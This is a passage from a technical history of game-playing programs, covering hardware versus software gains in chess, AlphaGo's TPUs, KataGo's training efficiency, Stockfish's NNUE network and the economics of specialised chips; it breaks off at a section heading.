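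The Swedish association's ratings show why it is hard to separate the contributions of software and hardware after the fact. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* plots the association's best program each year from 1984 to 2018 and finds nearly steady growth, except for a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. Grace traced the jump to the association's introduction of computers with twice the processor speed, four times the cores and a 64-bit system, and to the arrival of Rybka 3 on the list at the same time. Other lists, which had kept their hardware, also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared. The change of hardware raised the average program on the Swedish list by 120 points.

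*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) makes the strongest statistical case for hardware. Across 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in strength. For Go, with 104 observations since 1990, the gain per tenfold increase was almost the same, at 246 points, but computing power accounted for only 49 percent of the variation.

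Computers and programs improved over the same years, and the calculation behind the 88 percent figure has no separate measure of software. If both improve steadily, the share attributed to compute includes most of the gain from software. The figure therefore does not show that hardware caused 88 percent of the progress. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing to engineers' experiments and to the large sums that developers spent on computers. Both are good evidence that compute helps, but neither shows how much software contributed. Thompson and colleagues also make an exception for chess after 1997, when the cost of the computers used fell and developers had less reason to prove that extra speed was worth the money.

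### Memory, self-play and knowledge from later machines

Christiano wanted the new program to have only as much memory as the old computer. Hippke's 2020 experiment used the same amount of memory at every speed, which favours the modern program. The effect is probably small, since Hippke estimates that the size of the transposition table changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. The modern program may have been at a larger disadvantage because nobody had optimised Stockfish 8 for a 486. Hippke thought that running it unchanged might make it a few times slower than it could be.

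Self-play exaggerates rating differences, because two versions of a program share most of their knowledge and the better one often wins where they differ. Larry Kaufman estimates in *Komodo 8 Announcement* that the exaggeration is 20 to 25 percent for related programs. Stockfish's self-play gap of 631 points is 66 percent larger than the CCRL's 379. The Houdini and Stockfish 8 series also come from self-play, so they probably overstate what a doubling is worth against other opponents.

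Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13 used games of 30 seconds or less. With more time, extra compute should add fewer than 189 points to Stockfish 3's rating. The gap between the two versions might also narrow, so it is unclear whether software's share of the improvement would rise or fall. Hippke expected it to stay about the same but did not test this.

A harder problem is that later computers helped create the modern programs. Stockfish's developers test changes by running a huge number of games on Fishtest, a network of computers. *Estimating Idea Production* found that the number of tests per day grew by 23 percent a year while Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year. It also found some evidence, though weaker than hoped, that more testing speeds up progress. A 1994 computer may have been able to run Stockfish 8, but programmers in 1994 could not have run all the games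 that shaped it. Hippke's experiments neither exclude knowledge gained this way nor measure its effect. Christiano wanted it excluded, or at least measured, because it can make human research look more productive than it was.

### Neural networks on old computers

Programs built around large neural networks depend even more on later machines. In 2020 Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with such a network and normally runs on a GPU. It lost more strength than Stockfish 8 when Hippke reduced its compute, especially without a GPU. Hippke estimated that it would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium at tournament speed, while Stockfish 8 needed half the compute for the same rating. Some larger networks would not fit in an old computer's memory, so they could not run on it.

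Hippke was also interested in whether a future general AI could run on the many computers already in use as soon as it was developed. The chess results with Stockfish suggest a large overhang of this kind. But Hippke noted that if the AI needed GPUs or TPUs with a lot of memory, most older computers could not run it, and the overhang would be smaller until manufacturers had made enough of those chips.

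## AlphaGo's TPUs and the move of Go to consumer GPUs, 2015–2026

Go players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a board, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board at the end. In 2007 the best programs still could not beat good human players, but Feng-hsiung Hsu, then at Microsoft Research Asia, forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a machine could play at world-champion level within ten years, using the same brute-force search as Deep Blue.

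Such a machine would have to search a much larger tree, because a Go player has about 200 moves to choose from on average, nearly ten times as many as a chess player. Positions are also hard to score, because a stone counts only if the opponent cannot capture it. Working out whether one group of stones can be captured can take a search of 1,000 to a million positions. More than ten groups may be in doubt at once, and the fate of one can affect its neighbours.

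Hsu proposed to shrink the tree by pruning. Alpha-beta reduces the effective branching factor from 200 to its square root, about 14. Null-move pruning, used again inside its own shallower searches, takes the square root again, reducing the factor to about 3.8. To save work on scoring, the machine would store each result about a group of stones and reuse it until something changed in that part of the board.

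Hsu expected a new chip to be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Combining 480 of these chips would multiply the speed by another 100, and ten years of progress in manufacturing would multiply it by 100 again. The machine would then be a million times as fast as Deep Blue and search more than 100 trillion positions per second. Hsu's gut feeling was that a trillion positions per second would be enough, in which case university students could build the machine from FPGAs.

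In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1. Hsu had been right about the date, while other experts had predicted that it would take at least another ten years, according to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016). However, he was wrong about the method. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against the European champion Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Special hardware helped, as Hsu expected, but it had no circuits for Go.

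### Two networks and a tree search

Before AlphaGo, the strongest Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search and had reached strong amateur level. They evaluated a position by averaging the results of many rollouts, which are games played from that position to the end with quickly chosen moves. This works because a finished game is easy to score.

AlphaGo added two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from an internet Go server, and it then predicted the human player's move in 57 percent of new positions. DeepMind improved a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game the improved copy played against itself.

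During a game, AlphaGo builds a search tree by repeating four steps:

1. It follows the most promising moves from the current position until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. The policy network gives a probability to each move in the new position.
3. The value network scores the position, a rollout plays it to the end, and AlphaGo averages the two results.
4. AlphaGo adds this score to the running average of every move on the path.

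When the time is up, it plays the move it has visited most often. The most promising move in step 1 is the one with the highest Q + U, where Q is the move's average score so far and

U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times AlphaGo has visited it, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and AlphaGo has visited a position's moves 100 times in all. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average of 0.55, so its total is 0.55 + 0.5 × 10/81, or 0.61. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 9 visits and an average of 0.50, so its total is 0.50 + 0.2 × 10/10, or 0.70. AlphaGo tries B next, although A has the better average. A move with a probability near zero gets almost no visits, which is how the program handles 200 choices per turn.

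Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo on a single machine with different parts removed. The full program was rated 2,890, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the best earlier program. Without the value network the rating fell to 2,416, and without rollouts it fell to 2,177. The policy network alone, with no search, was rated 1,517.

### Why multiplication became the bottleneck

The networks slowed the search down. AlphaGo's rollout policy needed 2 microseconds to choose a move, and the policy network needed 3 milliseconds, 1,500 times as long. Nearly all of that time went into multiplication. In the network that played Fan Hui, a typical layer computed 192 numbers for each of the 361 points on the board. Each number was a weighted sum of the previous layer's 192 numbers at that point and at the eight points around it. One layer therefore took

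361 × 192 × 9 × 192 ≈ 120 million multiplications

The network had 11 such layers and a somewhat smaller first layer, for a total of about 1.4 billion multiplications per position. Hsu's highest estimate for a Deep Blue chip was 40,000 ordinary instructions per position.

A computer can compute each layer of the network by multiplying two matrices, one holding the numbers from the board and the other the network's weights. The calculation has the same form for every position and does not involve the rules of Go. A chip that multiplies matrices quickly will therefore speed up AlphaGo, even if it was not designed for Go.

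### Google's first TPU

Google had built such a chip for other reasons. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) traces it to a 2013 projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would force Google to double its data centres. Google designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months. This first version only ran networks that were already trained, and Google bought GPUs for the training.

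The main part of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Each multiplier holds one of the network's weights. Input numbers enter from the left and move across the grid, and each multiplier multiplies the passing number by its weight and adds the product to a running sum. The chip can use a number many times after reading it from memory once, which saves energy because reading a large memory takes much more power than arithmetic. At 700 MHz, counting multiplications and additions separately, the grid's top speed is

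65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

The multipliers work with 8-bit whole numbers, which have only 256 possible values. Training usually needs more precision, but a trained network can generally tolerate the rounding. An 8-bit multiplication can use a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication.

The TPU has no circuits specific to Go, unlike Belle, whose circuits encoded how chess pieces move. Its five main instructions read data, read weights, multiply matrices, apply a simple function to the results, and write them back. Ordinary software on the host computer handles the rules of the game and the search tree. AlphaGo was one of six programs that Jouppi and colleagues used to test the chip; the others included programs for search ranking, translation and image recognition. AlphaGo and the image program used a type of network that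 made up only 5 percent of the TPU's work in July 2016.

On average, the TPU ran the six programs 15 to 30 times as fast as a server CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU of the same period. Individual programs ranged from no faster than on the GPU to 60 times as fast. Jouppi and colleagues do not label the Go network in their tables, but it is identifiable because it uses each weight 2,888 times for a batch of eight inputs, and eight Go boards have 2,888 points (8 × 361). This network ran 25 times as fast on the TPU as on the GPU and 40 times as fast as on the CPU. It also reached 86 trillion operations per second, the highest speed of the six.

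The comparison favours the TPU somewhat. The CPU used floating-point arithmetic, and one of the other programs ran about 3.5 times faster on it when switched to 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's later P40 GPU could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half the TPU's top speed, but Google could not have bought it in early 2015.

### The machines that played

The ratings below are for play at five seconds per move and come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

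| Version | Best-known result | Hardware used to play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | beat leading professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | one machine with 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | one machine with 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

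Press reports sometimes confuse the first two machines. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gives 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs for the Lee match, but those figures come from the paper on the version that played Fan Hui.

AlphaGo Master used one-twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee, but its rating was more than 1,100 points higher. Increasing the original AlphaGo's hardware from 8 GPUs to 176, with a similar increase in CPUs, had raised its rating by only 250 points, or about 56 per doubling.

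Most of the later improvement came from the networks. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues compared several designs trained on the same games. A residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, gained more than 600 points over AlphaGo Lee's design. Merging the policy and value networks into one gained about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero also used no rollouts, which had occupied most of the CPUs in 2015. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, only 89 points below the machine with 176 GPUs. These ratings come largely from games between related programs, which tend to exaggerate differences, but AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training, which leaves little doubt that it was stronger.

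### The machines that trained

The four TPUs were only enough to play. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, by playing against itself. At each move, a tree search produced better probabilities than the network had given on its own. Training then adjusted the network to reduce the error

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's prediction of it, π is the search's probabilities for the moves and p is the network's. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The improved network then guided the search in the next games.

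DeepMind used 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers to adjust AlphaGo Zero's neural network, and playing the training games took far more computing. The program played 4.9 million games in the three-day run, at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is about 4,500 days of play, so some 1,500 games must have been in progress at any moment.

AlphaZero followed in late 2017 and used the same general method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In Go, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts AlphaZero's main Go run at 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. Nearly all of this went into playing games. According to a forum post by Milos in *AlphaZero beats AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish, and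 Elmo*, the 5,000 were first-generation TPUs used for self-play, and 64 second-generation TPUs were used to train the network.

Milos estimated that a GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card, would need about 1,000 years to train such a network. Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, replied that the calculation was wrong and that volunteers could train one with less computing than Stockfish's developers had used.

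### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

Volunteers soon began donating time on their GPUs to train Leela Zero, an open-source program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, and the training went on for several years. Facebook instead trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 of Nvidia's V100 data-centre GPUs for about two weeks. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) recounts that ELF OpenGo beat professional players. *Learning to Play* (2026) also lists PhoenixGo, a strong program from the Chinese company Tencent. All three programs followed DeepMind's published method, and none needed a TPU.

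KataGo reduced the computation needed for training. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, trained it from random play in 19 days on at most 28 V100s. In three matches of 400 games against ELF's final network, with each program running on a single V100, KataGo scored between 60 and 64 percent, a lead of roughly 70 to 95 rating points.

| Training run | Hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|
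| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, 19-day run | up to 28 V100 GPUs | 1.4 GPU-years |

The factor of about 50 between ELF and KataGo is a fair comparison because both used the same model of GPU, whereas TPU-years and GPU-years are not equivalent. Wu found a similar factor by estimating the computation in each program's self-play games. By the same estimate, KataGo learned at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero.

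To find out where the savings came from, Wu removed one technique at a time in training runs of about two days. The factors show how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength without each technique:

| Technique | Factor |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 |
| Global pooling, which gives the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 |
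| Varying the size of the search from move to move | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Trying unlikely moves without teaching the network to prefer them | 1.25 |

The ownership prediction helps because the result of a game is a single bit of information. If KataGo loses after misjudging one corner, a prediction for each of the 361 points helps show which part of the board was responsible, which the result alone cannot do.

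KataGo varies the search size because its network needs many finished games to learn who is winning, but deep searches to learn good moves. At first it searched 600 positions on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. This let it play more than twice as many games as searching 600 every time, and it learned move probabilities only from the deep searches.

The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspected that the short runs understated the gains, since several techniques helped more as training went on, and attributed part of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. KataGo also started with a small network that needed about a twenty-fourth as much computation per position as its final one. Of the measured gain, a factor of about 3.6 came from techniques that could work in other games and 2.6 from techniques that used knowledge of Go, which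 was now in software that anyone could change.

Large training runs continued even after training came to need less compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, or about 41 GPU-years. They were stronger than the networks from the 19-day run and took about 30 times as much compute.

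### What one consumer GPU can do in 2026

A player who downloads KataGo's finished network pays none of that cost. Wu rated the network from the 19-day run as superhuman when it searched 1,600 positions per move. It had 20 blocks of two layers, with 256 numbers per point, so one position takes about

40 × 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 ≈ 8.5 billion multiplications

A whole move takes about 27 trillion operations, counting additions. Consumer graphics cards in 2026 can comfortably sustain 10 trillion operations per second, enough to compute a move in less than three seconds. A smaller network from the same run, which Wu also rated as superhuman, would need a little over one second. A single home computer can therefore play superhuman Go at a normal pace.

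Training on a single GPU is slower but now feasible. A card as fast as a V100 would take about 17 months to repeat KataGo's 19-day run and 74 years to repeat ELF's. Wu mentions several people who had trained KataGo from scratch to strong amateur level on one GPU within days.

### Did GPUs overtake the TPU?

Commodity processors "overtook" special-purpose hardware in chess, where the winning programs ran on general-purpose processors, but the word does not describe Go very well. Go programs moved from one kind of parallel processor to another. A GPU is itself specialised for parallel arithmetic, and the V100s that trained ELF and KataGo are AI accelerators, like the TPU.

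Wu tested KataGo against ELF and Leela Zero, whose networks were public, but not against AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero. KataGo clearly learned more efficiently than ELF, but its strength relative to DeepMind's programs is uncertain because there is no match result between them.

In 2016, running a superhuman Go program took 48 chips from Google's data centres. A few years later, people could download one for free and run it on a graphics card. Go programs still benefit greatly from a parallel processor, while chess programmers found a way to run small neural networks on ordinary CPUs.

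## Neural-network chess on ordinary processors, 2018–2026

In 2018 volunteers began training Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that applies AlphaZero's method to chess, as Leela Zero did for Go. A network with 20 blocks of two layers and 256 numbers per square, about the size of AlphaZero's, needs

40 × 64 × 9 × 256 × 256 ≈ 1.5 billion multiplications

for each position, which is too many for a CPU to search quickly. In May 2018, *CCRL 40/40 Rating List* (2018) gave an early version a rating of 2651, and a reader soon asked for a test on a fast GPU.

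Even on a GPU, Leela searched only 40,000 positions per second when Stockfish, with a handwritten evaluation function, searched 100 million, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*. Starting a calculation on a GPU causes a delay, however small the calculation. Leela therefore collects positions from many lines of search and sends them to the GPU in batches, as Matovic (2026) explains in *TCEC S29 division P started*. Leela's Monte Carlo tree search can work this way, but alpha-beta search cannot easily do so because it uses each result to decide what to skip next.

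With enough GPUs, Leela was slightly stronger than Stockfish for a time. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a series of online tournaments for chess programs, ends each season with a 100-game match called the superfinal. Leela beat Stockfish there 53.5–46.5 in 2019 and 52.5–47.5 in 2020. It also won a 200-game match on Chess.com, according to *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020). The 106–94 score corresponds to a lead of only 21 rating points.

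### A network designed for CPUs

In 2018 Yu Nasu introduced NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network for shogi that an alpha-beta program can run on a CPU. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*, shogi programs such as YaneuraOu combined it with a search based on Stockfish's. Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote YaneuraOu, predicted that NNUE would make Stockfish about 100 points stronger. In 2019 Hisayori Noda, known as Nodchip, built NNUE into Stockfish 10 to show that it could work.

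The network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 evaluates a position in three stages:

1. **Inputs.** Each input stands for a king on one square and another piece on another, such as "White's king on e1 and a white knight on g1". With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and 10 kinds of piece (kings do not count), there are 40,960 inputs. The network has one such set for White's king and one for Black's. An input is 1 if the combination is on the board and 0 otherwise.
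2. **The wide first layer.** Each set of inputs feeds 256 sums. Since every input is 0 or 1, the program does not have to multiply anything. It adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1 and ignores the rest.
3. **The small layers.** The resulting 512 numbers pass through two layers of 32 numbers each, which produce a single score. These layers use 8-bit whole numbers, as Google's first TPU did, and take 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications.

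Näf's *NNUE* describes an "accumulator" that stores the sums from the first layer, so that the program recalculates only what a move has changed. Suppose White opens by moving the knight from g1 to f3. The board has 30 pieces besides the kings, so 30 inputs in each set are 1. In White's set, the input for the knight on g1 changes to 0 and the one for the knight on f3 changes to 1. The same happens in Black's set, where the inputs combine the white knight with Black's king on e8. For each set, the program subtracts the old input's 256 weights from the stored sums and adds the new input's weights.

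| Method | Work in the first layer |
|---|---|
| Multiply every input by its weights | 2 × 40,960 × 256 ≈ 21 million multiplications |
| Add the weights of all active inputs | 2 × 30 × 256 = 15,360 additions |
| Update only the inputs that changed | 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 additions and subtractions |

Updating therefore saves 14 of every 15 operations in the first layer. The program still has to recompute the small layers each time, so the total for the whole network falls only from 32,800 operations to 18,464. Most of the efficiency comes from having so few active inputs.

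A capture changes three inputs in each set because it also removes a piece. A king move takes more computation because every input in that king's set includes the king's square, so the program has to add up that set again. When the search takes back a move, the program can reuse the sums it stored before the move. In a network like Leela's, a change on one square affects nearly every number in the later layers, so the program can reuse little.

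### What NNUE added to Stockfish

Stockfish's developers adopted NNUE on August 6, 2020, after testing it against the handwritten evaluation. With one processor thread per program, the new version won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a score of 63 percent. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* puts the gain at 92.8 rating points, plus or minus 2.1. Another 40,000 games with eight threads showed a gain of 89.5 points.

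Both versions had the same amount of time, so the gain already accounts for the time spent running the network. NNUE halved Stockfish's speed to 50 million positions per second, by cp4space's figures. Unlike Deep Blue's team, whose circuits added chess knowledge without slowing the search, Stockfish's developers accepted a slower search, and the better evaluation more than made up for it. Extra speed also helped less by then, as Hippke's tests with Stockfish 8 suggest.

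The effect against Leela is much harder to see. In the thread begun by Uski (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, Uri Blass lists past superfinal scores, which can be combined with the official table in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*:

| Season | Year | Stockfish's score against Leela, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2019 | 46.5 |
| 17 | 2020 | 47.5 |
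| 18 | 2020 | 53.5 |
| 19 (first with NNUE) | 2020 | 54.5 |
| 24 | 2023 | 52 |
| 26 | 2024 | 57 |
| 28 | 2025 | 57.5 |

Stockfish had already regained the title in season 18, before it used NNUE. It scored one point higher in the next season, a gain equivalent to about 7 rating points rather than 90. Chance could explain part of the difference, because each match has a standard error of about three points out of 100. Leela also improved between the two seasons, and tests between related versions of a program exaggerate gains. NNUE probably helped Stockfish keep its lead, but the superfinals do not show how much.

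Stockfish 16.1 removed the handwritten evaluation altogether, according to its release announcement. The developers report that version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. Version 18 gave the network new inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Belle's circuits had also detected such threats.

### Stockfish and Leela in 2026

Leela did not reach the TCEC superfinal in season 29, which ran from January to April 2026. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the leading scores in the qualifying division as 35 points for Stockfish, 34 for Reckless and 31 for Leela, from 56 games each. Reckless, by Arseniy Surkov, runs on CPUs like Stockfish and first applied to enter TCEC less than two years earlier. Stockfish won the superfinal 59–41, equivalent to a lead of about 63 rating points.

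Leela may still be a tougher opponent for Stockfish than Reckless is. Uski pointed out that Leela scored 50 percent against Stockfish in the qualifying division, though over only eight games. Blass preferred to compare superfinals, and Leela did slightly better in season 28's than Reckless did in season 29's.

These results depend heavily on the hardware. Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) reports that TCEC installed eight RTX 5090 graphics cards for programs such as Leela and two server CPUs, with 256 cores in total, for programs such as Stockfish. The 5090 is a consumer card. In the season 26 superfinal, according to the Leela Chess Zero project, Leela had used two A100s, which are data-centre GPUs. Graham Banks, a tester for the CCRL rating list, wrote in Uski's thread that giving Leela so much GPU power was "like tying a rocket to a horse." There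 is no neutral way to decide how many GPUs equal 256 CPU cores.

CCRL's tests use much cheaper hardware. Banks (2026) explains in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* that the testers adjust playing times to match an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013. On CCRL's list for Chess960, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position, Reckless 0.9.0 is rated 4101, Stockfish 18 is rated 4093, and Leela is rated 4080 on an RTX 5050, a low-end consumer graphics card. Leela's margin of error is 21 points, so the list does not show which of the three is strongest. In May, Stockfish 17.1 led CCRL's list for ordinary chess at fast speeds, with a rating of 3792 on eight CPU cores (CCRL, 2026).

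*Testrun Reckless-0.10-dev, 27.000 games*, a private rating list based on very fast games, puts Leela first with 3806.6 and Stockfish 18 second with 3801.9. The hardware was probably similar to the 16-core desktop CPU and RTX 4080 Super used for *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025), since the same tester appears to have produced both lists.

One tournament came closer to an equal comparison by giving every program the same laptop processor. Leela, running without a GPU, scored 6.5 out of 10 and finished third, half a point behind the leaders, according to the Leela Chess Zero project's history. Leela plays best with a GPU, but this result suggests that it remains competitive without one, although ten games are too few to establish a ranking.

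### Vector instructions

Stockfish's speed depends on modern CPUs' vector instructions, which suit neural networks well because they apply one operation to many numbers at once. With AVX2, which Intel introduced in the i7-4770K's generation, a 256-bit register can hold 32 of the 8-bit numbers in the small layers or 16 of the 16-bit sums in the first layer. The update after the knight move therefore takes 64 vector additions and subtractions instead of 1,024 ordinary ones. The newer AVX-512 instructions can process twice as many numbers at a time.

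Stockfish 19 detects which instructions a processor supports and selects the fastest suitable code. Stockfish 16 had already reduced the work by exploiting sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by the many zeros that pass between the neural network's layers. On the most powerful hardware, version 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second, according to the Stockfish project, about four times Deep Blue's average against Kasparov. Even on old or low-end computers, it is stronger than any human.

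### The computing behind the download

Making Stockfish took far more computing than running it does. The developers trained its first network on millions of positions scored by searches of moderate depth. That network produced the original gain of about 90 points without Leela's help, but later networks learned from Leela's data. By version 18, the developers could train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19 they used hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish therefore benefits from evaluations that a much larger network made on GPUs, although its own network is small enough to run on a CPU.

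At 40,000 positions per second, evaluating 100 billion positions once each would take about 29 days. If each evaluation came from a search of 800 positions, the number AlphaZero used in training, the work would take about 63 years on the same machine. The actual time depends on the size of the Leela network, the GPU and how deeply Leela searched each position.

Testing also takes a lot of computing, which volunteers donate through Fishtest. In the first NNUE test, each side had 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move. In the second, it had 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move and used eight threads. If a typical game lasted 60 moves by each side and the programs used all their time, the two tests took

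60,000 × 32 + 40,000 × 64 × 8 ≈ 22 million core-seconds

or about 260 days on one processor core. The same computing would let Stockfish think for ten seconds on a single core about each of 2.2 million moves. These were the tests for just one change. Fishtest can spread such work across tens of thousands of cores, according to Stockfish's announcement of version 16. With 10,000 cores, both tests would take less than 40 minutes.

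### A student chess machine

Engineers still occasionally build chess circuits. In 2024 two MIT students, Arjun Barrett and Dylan Isaac, built River, a chess engine on a small FPGA. It has hardware for generating, making, evaluating and sorting moves, and runs an alpha-beta search with quiescence search. *River Chess Engine Final Report* gives its strength as about 2200 in the summary and 2000 to 2200 in the evaluation. Barrett and Isaac based the estimate on their own games against River and the average quality of its moves, not on rated games. By that estimate, River is roughly as strong as Belle was in the early 1980s.

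The evaluation function caused most of the problems. Adding 64 numbers took so long that the students had to lower the clock speed from 100 to 50 MHz. The evaluator also took up so much space that the design did not fit on their first FPGA. On a larger one it used 77 percent of the logic slices, which left no room for a second copy of the search.

The students blame River's weakness compared with modern software on its lack of a transposition table and NNUE. Both would have been hard to fit into River's pipeline, in which each circuit passes its result to the next. Memory is another obstacle to NNUE. The first layer of Stockfish's 2020 network has about 10.5 million weights, or 21 megabytes at two bytes each. The largest FPGA in the family the students used has less than two megabytes of block memory, so River would have to keep fetching weights from a slower external chip.

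Barrett and Isaac conclude that chess hardware is "significantly more efficient" than software, but they give no measurements of power use or positions per second. But River shows that two students can now build a master-level chess machine on an off-the-shelf FPGA. Software has also become far more compact. Chessdom reports that 4,096-byte chess programs now have ratings above 3100 on the computer scale.

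## Why chess chips were displaced while AI accelerators spread

The maker of a custom chip has to recover the cost of designing it. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) puts the cost of producing a specialised chip in 2018 at about $80 million with the newest manufacturing technology and $30 million with an older one. CPU makers also have high fixed costs but spread them over far more chips. For decades their sales paid for research that made CPUs faster, and faster CPUs attracted more buyers. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and new factories in about ten years. Chess programmers who wrote for PCs benefited from this spending for the price of a new computer.

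### When a specialised chip is worth buying

Thompson and Spanuth's model of the choice between a specialised chip and a CPU depends on four quantities: the fixed cost of the design, the number of chips sold, the speed-up over a CPU, and the yearly improvement in CPUs. It compares one specialised chip with a series of CPUs that a buyer could get, one after another, for the same total price. If CPUs improve by a fraction g each year and the series lasts Y years, the specialised chip does more computing overall when its speed-up is greater than

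((1 + g)^Y − 1) / (Y × ln(1 + g))

This is the average speed of the CPUs over those years, relative to the first one.

Suppose that a specialised chip is 100 times as fast as a CPU, and that CPUs improve by 48 percent a year, as they did at their peak. The model assumes that the specialised chip has a fixed cost of $30 million and a production cost of $50 per chip, while a CPU costs $50 to produce plus $50 in fixed costs. If the maker sells 83,000 specialised chips, the fixed cost comes to about $360 per chip, so each is about four times as expensive as a CPU. For the same money, the buyer could have four CPUs in succession and use each for four years. After 16 years or so, the latest CPU would be more than 600 times as fast as the first, and the average over the period would be about 100 times. At that sales volume the two choices are equally good, and with fewer sales the CPUs would be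 better.

Before CPU improvement slowed to 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013, a chip only twice as fast as a CPU would have had to sell about a million copies to be worthwhile. Thompson and Spanuth calculate that at the slower rate, 81,000 chips are enough for a twofold speed-up and 15,000 for a 100-fold one. The figure of 15,000 is too low for most buyers. At that volume each chip costs about 20 times as much as a CPU, so the model compares it with about 80 years of CPUs, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip.

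The model also leaves out changes in software. Both processors do the same calculation throughout, so the CPU can catch up only by becoming faster.

### How long a speed advantage lasts

A simpler formula can include software. If a chip starts with an s-fold lead and its rivals double their effective speed every T years, the lead lasts

L = T × log₂(s)

years, because a lead of s is worth log₂(s) doublings. A 100-fold lead is worth 6.64. When processors and software both improve, their rates add up, so the doubling time becomes shorter:

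| What improves | Doubling time | Life of a 100-fold lead |
|---|---|---|
| Processors double in speed every 18 months | 1.5 years | 10 years |
| Software that the chip cannot adopt also doubles in efficiency every 18 months | 0.75 years | 5 years |
| Processors gain only 20 percent a year | 3.8 years | 25 years |
| Processors gain 20 percent a year and software doubles in efficiency every 18 months | 1.1 years | 7 years |

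These rows are only illustrations, because real progress is uneven and the chip's maker may release a successor. The last row shows that slow progress in processors does little to protect a chip if software it cannot use keeps improving.

Deep Blue is a rough test of the formula. In 1997 it averaged 126 million positions per second, 360 to 900 times as many as the best PC programs. With a doubling every 18 months, PC programs would have reached that speed between 2010 and 2012. They improved a little more slowly: Deep Fritz searched 9.46 million positions per second in 2006, which implies a doubling every 19 to 24 months. At that rate, PC programs would have matched Deep Blue's speed between 2012 and 2014. But Deep Fritz had already beaten the world champion in 2006. If it was about as strong as Deep Blue, better software had shortened the wait by six or seven years.

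### Why chess was a poor market for a chip

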